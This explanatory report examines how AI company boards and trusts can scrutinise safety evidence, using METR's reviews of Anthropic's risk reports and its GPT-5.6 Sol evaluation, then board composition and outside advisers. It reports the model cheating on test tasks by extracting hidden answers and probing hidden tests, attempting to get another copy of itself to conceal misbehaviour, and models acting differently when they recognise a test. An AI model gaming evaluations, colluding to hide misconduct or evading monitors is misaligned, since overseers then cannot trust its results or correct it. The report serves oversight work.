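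At first, three of the sixteen said a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR worried that a conversation with the company might put more pressure on people than a form does, especially since Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

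It also learned that one of the five had never directly changed their answer. Anthropic believed this person was "clearly answering something different" and still reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that eleven people put the chance below 50% at first, four more did so after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

METR had other objections that relied more on its experience. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most that model might do.

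METR also questioned the argument itself. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect models to automate AI research before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought they probably would, but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models with human experts in each field. A model might also speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction.

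| Objection | METR's grade | What an overseer would have needed to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | A careful reading of the public report |
| Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk | Minor | The model's system card, which mentions the five people |
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | A careful reading, and the questionnaire to confirm it |
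| The title and layout could influence answers | Minor | The questionnaire |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements, but the report dropped that word | Minor | The questionnaire and the report side by side |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Records of the follow-up conversations |
| Staff may judge AI's abilities badly | Significant | Knowledge of research on such estimates |
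| AI research may not be the first field that models automate | Significant | A careful reading to spot the gap, and expertise in several fields to assess it |
| Research could speed up before models fully automate it | Significant | A careful reading to spot the gap, and research experience to assess it |

A director with no technical training could therefore have raised many of these objections, but some would have required documents that Anthropic had not published. The clearest example is the missing answer. It doesn't take technical training to see that a missing answer is not a "no", but METR only learned that the answer was missing by corresponding with Anthropic.

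The last objection is probably the most important for an overseer to pass on to a specialist. A lay reader can see that "the model cannot do all of the work" does not imply "the model cannot speed up the work", particularly when staff say in the same report that they get twice as much done. It is harder to say how much AI progress would speed up. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

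### METR's verdict and Anthropic's response

METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. METR accepted the rating anyway because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could.

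An overseer deciding whether to release the model in February would not have had the evidence from those months of public use. For them, the more relevant part of METR's verdict is that the report did not establish its own conclusion. That would have been a reason to ask for more evidence before approving the release, though not proof of danger. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

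Anthropic answered METR's questions and supplied more evidence in private, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still needed outside evidence to accept the rating. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it published a second version of the review that dropped those two objections and kept the rest. It recommends that readers use the original.

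Anthropic's August report addressed more of the substance by introducing a test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. According to thezvi, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The test results are better evidence than opinions about whether a model could do the work, although someone at Anthropic still had to choose the 85% threshold.

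The August report also covered acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, the level its safety policy treats as an early warning. Anthropic also looked at other fields, though some of that evidence was thin. For example, thezvi notes that the estimated 10% speed-up in robotics came from one interview.

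### How GPT-5.6 Sol got three different time horizons

METR also had to deal with doubtful results in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model may finish in minutes a task that takes a person a day, so the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

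Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR uses that word when a model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about tests that it was not supposed to see. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and got very different results depending on how it counted those attempts:

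| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how a few attempts can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If p is the success rate on tasks of length t, and each doubling of task length reduces the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6, the time horizon H is given by:

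log₂ H = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6

Counting the three cheating attempts as failures gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon of about 10 hours. Discarding them leaves four successes in seven attempts and a horizon of about 22 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 70% and a horizon of about 43 hours. The model did the same things in each case. METR's real results varied more, partly because the higher figures are far longer than its tasks, so METR had to extend the curve beyond its data. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

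The best rule depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the question is how much useful work the model will do, cheating should count as failure, because a program that copies the expected answer is no use to a customer. But this may understate the model's abilities, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. If the question is whether the model could break into a computer system, some of the cheating is evidence of skill. Discarding the doubtful attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

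An overseer who saw only the 11.3-hour result could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Opus 4.6, the comparison Transformer draws. METR published all three results and said none was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

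This was a reasonable way to reach a conclusion when the main test had failed, but it made the conclusion depend again on the developer's own evidence. It also assumed that the model had not jumped far ahead of the trend. An independent measurement could have helped check that assumption. A non-specialist could have learned this by asking what METR's conclusion would rest on without the time horizon.

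METR also took some reassurance from incidents that OpenAI's monitoring had caught inside the company and that OpenAI had told METR about. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that such monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour too. About two weeks later, the monitoring failed to alert OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not refute METR's reasoning, which was about catching models with systematic dangerous tendencies. But the incidents that monitoring has caught are weak evidence about how many it misses. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at hiding them, and that evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

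### When the developer presents its evidence fairly

In March 2026, two months before it criticised Anthropic's case on automated research, METR published a more favourable review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

In its argument about sabotage, Anthropic claimed that its training methods were unlikely to give a model consistent dangerous goals, that tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them, and that it was too limited to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under the company's monitoring. Anthropic also used the same survey of 16 staff in the sabotage report as evidence of the model's limits. METR called the company's description of the survey result a minor overstatement, because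 five people had changed their answers. It also criticised Anthropic for relying on the survey to show what the model could not do, but the rest of the argument did not depend on it. The survey was the main evidence in the argument about automated research, so its flaws mattered much more there.

Although Anthropic presented its reasoning fairly, not all of it was sound. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals, because models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave well in it but differently elsewhere. METR thought that Anthropic had not studied this enough, and knew of bad behaviour that the company's assessment had missed. A director can ask how often the model seemed to recognise a test and whether it acted differently when it did, but only a specialist could judge how well the developer measured this.

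The review also shows how much an overseer can miss by reading only the final version of a safety report. METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic revised its report in response to these questions and to METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The revised report was better, but it showed readers less of what had been in dispute. An overseer can ask for the draft that the outside reviewer first saw and the reviewer's original objections.

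## Choosing technical members for a board or trust

An overseer who obtains the early draft of a safety report and the objections to it still needs someone who can judge them. The most direct solution is to make that person a member of the board or trust. Members are entitled to see the papers and are present when their colleagues decide, whereas an adviser can be left out. But there are few seats, and many qualified people have worked for a developer or may want to work for one.

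### Who sits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's oversight bodies

In October 2026, OpenAI's committee included two machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's trust had an astrophysicist, and its board's safety committee had nobody who had made a career in AI. Announcements by OpenAI (2024), the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic (2026), along with reports by Fortune (2024) and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, give the members' backgrounds:

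| Body | Member | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair) | 2024 | Professor and head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
| | Paul Christiano | 2026 | AI alignment researcher and government adviser on model testing |
| | Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command |
| | Adam D'Angelo (listed in 2024) | 2024 | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website |
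| | Nicole Seligman (listed in 2024) | 2024 | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (one seat vacant) | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| | Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Head of a national security think tank |
| | Ben Bernanke | 2026 | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| | Christopher Stubbs | 2026 | Astrophysicist, former dean of science at Harvard |
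| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan | 2026 | Physician-scientist, chief executive of Novartis |
| | Chris Liddell | 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House deputy chief of staff |

"Technical" covers several kinds of work, and someone who is excellent at one may know little about another:

| Experience | A claim this member could challenge | What they might overlook |
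|---|---|---|
| Training models | "If we stop this run now, we lose it" | How an attacker would use the finished model |
| Testing models | "It failed our test, so it can't do this" | Whether the company would notice the same behaviour outside a test |
| Computer security | "The sandbox will hold" | Whether training is giving the model a reason to get out |
| Safety research | "It behaved well in every test" | Ordinary failures, such as a filter that somebody switched off |

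The right choice of technical member depends on which decisions the body makes. A committee that reviews releases needs a tester most, because it will spend much of its time on test results. If it also has a say over training runs, it needs someone who has managed one and knows how disruptive a pause really is. A trust that only picks directors can manage with less technical expertise, but it must still be able to recognise a good tester in an interview.

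### Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI

OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board and the committee in August 2024. Carnegie Mellon University described him as a "technical director for OpenAI's governance". His research includes automated ways of measuring a model's robustness, meaning how well it keeps working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. This is closely related to one of the committee's main questions, whether safeguards hold under attack.

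Kolter also has ties to the industry. According to Datadog's speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, he co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, is its chief technical adviser, and is a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. Such work keeps his knowledge current. But frontier developers are natural customers for an AI security company, so a committee needs a rule about when such a member must step aside. If Kolter had stepped aside from a decision before Christiano arrived, the committee would have had no professional machine-learning researcher for that decision.

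Christiano's career shows how small the pool of qualified people is. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of Anthropic's first five trustees. He left the trust in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and the committee.

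He still advises the Center. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations is sensible because he could otherwise help test OpenAI's competitors, but it also means the government's testers can no longer use one of their most experienced people for testing. Anthropic's trust similarly lost his expertise two years earlier, when he was appointed elsewhere.

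In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He calls these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

He argues that AI that can do all AI research would improve itself, and that the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the almost ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argues that developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which might motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

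A committee benefits from a member who can make such an argument without the company's help. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate is several months to several years, so he doesn't have to start from OpenAI's figure when he judges whether its safeguards will be ready.

However, he and OpenAI agree on a lot. He cites its chief scientist approvingly on the danger of AI that rapidly improves itself, and he helped invent a training method that the whole industry uses. His public disagreement is mostly about whether developers are doing enough. A committee wanting to hear why AI might improve much more slowly, or why other harms deserve more attention, would need to ask someone else.

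Christiano also writes that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The presence of a respected critic on the board should not reassure the public, which can't see how often the other members follow his advice.

### The argument over generalists at Anthropic

Anthropic's trust started with more AI safety expertise than it had in 2026. Besides Christiano, its first trustees included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who left the trust in December 2023. The trust later appointed Fontaine from national security, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from law and Bernanke from economics.

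Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, reviewed the trust before Stubbs joined. He thought foreign policy and economic disruption might be well represented, but loss of control and alignment less so. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The endorsement suggests Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that he could judge the quality of a test for it.

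Anthropic's plan for its trust still calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, unless AI safety is defined broadly enough to include national security.

Critics of appointing only non-specialists say that the resulting board or trust cannot take part in technical disputes. When the developer says a model is safe and an outside researcher disagrees, the members have to choose between them by reputation. Most trustees and directors also have other demanding jobs, which leaves them little time to learn the subject.

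Anthropic's announcements give reasons for choosing trustees from a range of fields, including some in which an AI researcher has no special training. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said the trust's membership reflected an expectation that AI would reshape society, from global health to international security and the functioning of democracy. It expected Bernanke to help with its research on how AI affects the economy.

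A stronger argument for generalists is that when to follow a developer's advice depends partly on how bad an accident would be, as the earlier example showed. A specialist can estimate how often a developer misses dangerous models, but has no special authority to decide how much harm the public should risk in return for better medicines or faster growth. People who have weighed similar risks and benefits in government or public health may make that decision better.

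This argument works better for the trust than for the board's safety committee. The trust mainly chooses directors, so it needs to recognise expertise more than to have it. But if neither the trustees nor the directors they choose can judge a test result, the company's own staff will judge it for them. This was the case at Anthropic by October 2026, unless the safety committee's two members had outside help.

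Stubbs, the trust's newest member, may be a useful compromise. He helped to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Kahn reports that Stubbs uses AI tools daily in his research and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when a model answers the same question differently each time.

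Stubbs has spent his career working out whether surprising measurements are real, rather than training language models. That experience would have helped with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the hard part was deciding how to treat doubtful data and how far to extrapolate from it. It would help less with judging whether further training could have raised a model's score, which takes experience with models.

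### How well experience in regulated industries transfers

When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, compared this with the company's task of getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale.

Some experience from running drug trials should transfer well. Researchers normally state in advance which result will count as success. A company has to explain why it changed this measure after seeing the data, or why it counted a patient who never answered as one who got better. Someone who has run drug trials therefore has good reason to question Anthropic's decisions in 2026 to reword a capability threshold and to count a missing survey answer as a "no".

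AI development also differs from drug development in important ways. A developer may keep training a model after testing it, while a drug stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. And drug companies answer to regulators who can refuse approval. Narasimhan has long experience of satisfying such a regulator, but at Anthropic his committee may have to act more like one.

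Liddell's experience is further from laboratory work. Anthropic emphasised his work in technology, public service and governance, and he has been finance chief of three very large companies. A finance chief has to know whether a reported number can be traced to records and who had the chance to alter it. It would be useful to ask the same questions about a safety report, but he couldn't tell from the answers whether the developer ran the right test.

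Directors can also learn through steady study. Of the nine objections METR raised to Anthropic's argument about automated research, six required close reading of the relevant documents but no technical training. This is encouraging, although the objections are much easier to recognize as simple now that METR's specialists have found them. The other three, all of which METR graded as significant, required research expertise to assess.

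A director who wants to learn could take one safety report at a time and trace one of its conclusions back to the original test results, with someone independent of the developer to answer questions. General briefings on AI are less useful, especially if the developer gives them, because the director then learns the developer's view of which problems matter.

### What happened when financial experts joined boards

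Companies have a longer record of appointing financial experts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to disclose whether their audit committee included a financial expert. Lawmakers hoped directors who understood the accounts would protect shareholders better.

In *Financial Expertise of Directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) examined how the financial decisions of 282 large American companies varied with the kinds of experts on their boards from 1988 to 2001. When commercial bankers joined a board, the company raised more outside finance and its investment depended less on the cash it had earned.

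The money went mainly to companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities. These were safe customers for a lender, but they had less use for the money than companies with promising projects they couldn't afford. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued larger bonds and made worse acquisitions. The experts clearly had influence, but they may have used it partly to benefit banks.

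In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) compared the financial expertise of American banks' independent directors with the risk their banks took around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They measured risk from each bank's balance sheet and share price. Banks with more expertise on the board took more risk before the crisis. They did slightly better than other banks until it began, then much worse.

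Minton and colleagues think this pattern arose because the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They found that it was not explained by powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve anything. If their interpretation is right, the directors were doing their job as they understood it, and people outside the bank paid for part of the result.

Neither study was an experiment, and a bank that planned to take more risk may have looked for directors who understood it. AI overseers also have different duties from bank directors. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, and OpenAI's committee is supposed to put safety before financial considerations. The studies are therefore poor evidence that AI experts would encourage recklessness, though they give some reason not to assume that an expert will be cautious. Expertise makes members more effective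 at pursuing whatever goals they have, so an overseer should examine a candidate's interests and duties as closely as their publications.

### When everyone follows the one expert

When a board has only one technical expert, the other members may take the expert's silence as approval of the developer's evidence. The minutes of a five-member board would then record five people's agreement, although only one person judged the evidence. If the expert also deferred to the developer, nobody on the board judged it. For example, a professor of machine learning may know little about pathogens and rely on the developer's biologists.

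Following the expert can still be the best choice. Suppose a committee of five has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and its one expert is right 80% of the time. The table compares some ways the committee could decide. When there are three experts, the committee follows their majority.

| How the committee decides | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the one expert | 80% |
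| The expert and four generalists vote independently, and each generalist is right 60% of the time | 75% |
| The same, but each generalist is right 70% of the time | 86% |
| It has three experts, each right 80% of the time, who make independent mistakes | 90% |
| The same three experts share an assumption that misleads them all in one case in ten | 87% |
| The three experts always make the same mistakes | 80% |

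When generalists are right only 60% of the time, voting independently makes the committee less accurate, so it is understandable that they follow the expert. At 70%, voting independently makes it more accurate. Study can therefore help a committee as much as another appointment, provided the members don't all learn from the same source. If all four generalists studied the developer's briefing, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their four votes would add little more than one vote would.

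The lower rows show that extra experts help less when their errors are correlated, and that three experts who always make the same mistakes are no better than one. Experts trained in the same industry are likely to share some assumptions. They may have used the same tests, worked for the same few companies and come to see the same risks as normal. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about what benefits the public, as Boston 25 News reports. She was talking about public benefit, but they could also fail to ask the right technical questions, such as how long developers should test a model before release.

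It is better to choose technical experts from different backgrounds than to rely on generalists alone, since someone who can't follow a technical argument may not notice which assumption to question. If the first expert trained models at a developer, the second might be an academic who researches attacks on models, or a security engineer from a bank or power company. It would also help to include someone who has publicly disagreed with the first expert about how dangerous AI is.

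The way a board or trust recruits can make its technical members less independent of the company. Anthropic's trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company. According to KSL, Anthropic is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee that deals with nominations. Management may know the field better than the trustees and suggest excellent people, but it will probably suggest people whose judgment it already respects. A critic whom management finds unreasonable may never reach the shortlist. Overseers can ask researchers outside the company for names before they see management's suggestions.

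### How many experts, with what seat and for how long

Two experts with different backgrounds seem a reasonable minimum for a body that makes decisions about particular models. Generalists can then hear the experts disagree, which is one of the few ways they can learn about a technical question. The second expert can also take over when the first has to step aside because of a conflict of interest. OpenAI's committee did not have two experts until September 2026, two years after Kolter joined.

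A technical member's influence also depends on whether the seat carries a vote. Kolter and Christiano can only observe the commercial company's board, though Fortune (2025) reports that Kolter also has access to the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. An observer hears the directors' reasons and can question them without taking on a director's duty to weigh stockholders' interests. But the directors can disregard an observer's objections when they vote.

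This is less of a problem for the two men because they also have votes on the committee, where they can act on what they hear. An expert who is only an observer can only try to persuade others. A written right to the directors' papers is especially valuable to such an expert, because an observer who learns about a test only from the presentation can't prepare a serious question.

Time may be the tightest limit on what an expert member can do. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February report in May, after sending the company questions and receiving several replies. An expert member who gives one day a week has about 13 days in those three months, and may have to spend some of them on another model. Kolter runs a university department and Narasimhan runs Novartis, so neither can easily add days when a release becomes contentious.

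A body could pay one technical member to work full-time or nearly full-time. That person could read the records, talk to engineers and follow a model from training to release. But the member would come to depend on the salary and would spend their days among the developer's staff. A fixed term that the developer cannot shorten would reduce the first problem. The part-time members would also have to do some of the technical work themselves, or they would again be following one expert.

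The board or trust also needs a rule about where members may work after they leave. Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who own no shares can still hope for a job, and those with scarce technical skills have the most reason to expect an offer. Banning trustees from joining the company for a year or two after they leave would make that hope less likely to affect their work. The ban might also put off some good candidates, because the field has few employers and joining the company is one of the main routes back into research.

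## Giving overseers their own advisers and staff

An overseer can employ its own analysts or engage an independent adviser, an expert whom it chooses and pays and who reports to it. Two full-time analysts work about ten times as many days as a technical member who serves one day a week, which gives them time to read test records and question engineers instead of relying on a summary. Advisers suit a single hard question, such as whether a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons was demanding enough. Staff are better at working out which question to ask, because they follow successive models and remember what the developer promised last time.

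### Keeping management out of the advice

Advisers and staff can end up serving the developer even when their contracts name the overseer as the client, so the overseer should settle the terms of their work before any results are in dispute.

The overseer should find the candidates itself, as with new board members, instead of starting from management's suggestions. Management should be able to object in writing, but not veto a candidate, because it may know of a real problem, such as current work for a competitor.

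The developer will usually pay for the advisers, because a board or trust rarely has much income of its own. Who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. If the overseer has an annual budget that management can't cut, signs the advisers' contracts and approves their invoices, the advisers have little to fear from reporting a critical finding. They are in a much weaker position if they have to ask the head of the team under review for each payment.

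Advisers also need the right to see the records that the developer's safety staff use, as soon as those staff get them, and to talk to engineers without a manager in the room. When the developer refuses a request, it should give its reason in writing. One refusal may be reasonable, but advisers can compare several to see whether the developer always withholds the same kind of evidence.

The adviser's report should go to the overseer first. Management can then correct factual errors and mark trade secrets, while the overseer keeps the original and a list of the changes. The overseer and developer should agree on publication at the start, since the developer will object most strongly after a bad result. The overseer can publish the conclusions and describe what it left out and why. Publishing everything would be a mistake, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers,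 and engineers may say less if they expect to see their words in print.

### What Anthropic's trust can request

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a stronger right to information than most outside bodies. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that an agreement lets trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. As worded, "resources" could include money for an adviser or staff.

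The company may refuse for certain purposes, and the lawyers give two examples: protecting confidential customer information, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. The words "clearly" and "manifestly" favour the trustees, since a merely expensive request should still succeed. But trustees need expertise to use this advantage. Suppose they ask Anthropic to repeat a test after training the model further on similar tasks, and the company replies that this would tie up scarce computers for weeks and teach the trustees nothing. A trustee without technical help can't tell whether that is true.

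Confidentiality could be a harder obstacle. Customer conversations may be the best evidence of how people misuse a model, but Anthropic has good reason not to share them with five part-time trustees. As a compromise, an adviser bound by a confidentiality agreement could read a random sample on the company's premises and report only the patterns to the trustees.

For years, outsiders had to rely on summaries of the rules of Anthropic's trust. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) was still asking the company to publish the trust agreement. On 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed its trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's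 $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

It is less clear whether the trust has technical staff. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees' independence and expertise but mentions no staff, though a cover summary could easily leave them out. The 2023 account mentions a Delaware trust institution that serves as an administrative trustee, but its narrow powers exist to keep the trust under Delaware law, not to help with a safety report.

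Staff would matter more now than in 2023 because Anthropic has given the trustees more technical work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires both the board and the trust to approve some risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this applies when Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger its model adds to what already exists. To check a claim about marginal risk, a trustee would have to know what both Anthropic's and its competitors' models can do.

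In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request an external review of a risk report, to approve the company's choice of reviewers and to receive regular briefings. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that July has separate sections on selecting these reviewers and on their timing and access. The right to request a review is valuable because the trustees can use it when the company would rather not have one. The right to approve reviewers is weaker than the right to choose them, because trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too close to the company but may never hear of a better one. In briefings, management tells the trustees what it thinks they should know.

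The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This is presumably meant to let the trust's directors try to stop the transfer. A few weeks' notice is of little use if the trustees have to spend it finding someone who can explain what the model does.

In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A small technical staff could change that without replacing any trustees. The trustees have experience of government, economics and science, and the staff could tell them which of the company's claims to doubt.

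The trust has at least one regular way to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's account of progress towards its mission, ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. The trustees would control the length and timing of a separate report, so they could publish it when something went wrong instead of once a year.

### Who advises OpenAI's committee

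When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it named two outside experts to support the committee. Rob Joyce had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and John Carlin had led the Justice Department's national security division. Both knew a great deal about how foreign governments break into American companies. That knowledge would help the committee judge whether someone could steal a model's weights, but it would be much less useful for judging whether a test had drawn out the model's full abilities.

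OpenAI said it would "retain and consult" the experts, and Joyce was already advising the company on security. The experts were therefore not independent in the sense used here, however frank they were in private. The announcement did not give the committee its own budget or promise that it would see the advice before management did. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, which left little time to find other advisers.

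The committee's other source of expertise was the company's own safety staff. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, by the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024), describes how their warnings reached the board at the time. A Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and the board. Leadership, which Caputo takes to mean the chief executive, appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the membership rotated every year. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore got their information from people chosen by the chief executive, even though they were supposed to act as a check on him.

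Caputo would give these teams some of the protections of an independent government agency. The board would ratify appointments, management could not freely remove members, and a separate fund would pay for the work even if the company stopped growing. He compares this with the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose money does not come from Congress. He accepts that the change would slow decisions and divert resources from products.

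The company's safety staff have an advantage over outside advisers because they already know the models and don't have to ask for access. But they would still work beside the people they assess, and many would hope to move to another job in the same company. They would also use the company's methods, so they would tend to make the same mistakes as management. An outside adviser who knows less about the model may be more likely to ask why the company tests it that way. A committee could use both by letting the safety staff contact its own adviser directly, who can judge when an internal disagreement deserves the members' time.

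### How three earlier ethics bodies ended

In 2016, DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google owns, created one of the better-equipped outside review bodies set up by an AI company. Its health division was then working with British hospitals on Streams, an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. Julian Huppert, a scientist and former member of Parliament, chaired the Independent Review Panel, whose members also included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* and a former head of the British government's digital service. DeepMind chose the unpaid members, but also gave them a budget and let them publish annual reports.

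The panel used its budget to buy expertise it lacked. It commissioned a security firm to test DeepMind Health's systems, and the firm found only minor weaknesses. The panel's 2018 report also discussed the division's unclear business model and ties to Google and warned about the risk of excessive monopoly power, which an in-house team would probably have found harder to write about.

The panel did not prevent the project's most serious failure, which began before the panel existed. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The regulator could compel the hospital to answer questions, but the panel had been invited to review only DeepMind. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team, and DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British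 business was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel still had its budget and its right to publish when it closed, but neither protected it from a reorganisation.

Google's 2019 advisory council had eight members, including researchers in machine learning and machine translation, a privacy economist and a philosopher of information. They had enough expertise to discuss Google's products knowledgeably, but Google dissolved the council before its first meeting, after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Because Google had picked the members, the dispute about one of them became a dispute about the company, which could end it by cancelling the council.

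Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board from 2018 to 2022. Its members included AI researchers, former police chiefs and civil liberties specialists, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school provided staff. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some ethnic groups. Axon agreed not to sell the feature, though this was probably easy because it had no such product on the market.

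In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members' advice had not stopped the announcement, but their resignations influenced the company because the board had published its earlier work and people knew who they were. However, members can resign only once, and Axon had less outside scrutiny after they left.

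### Why the law gives directors little reason to ask

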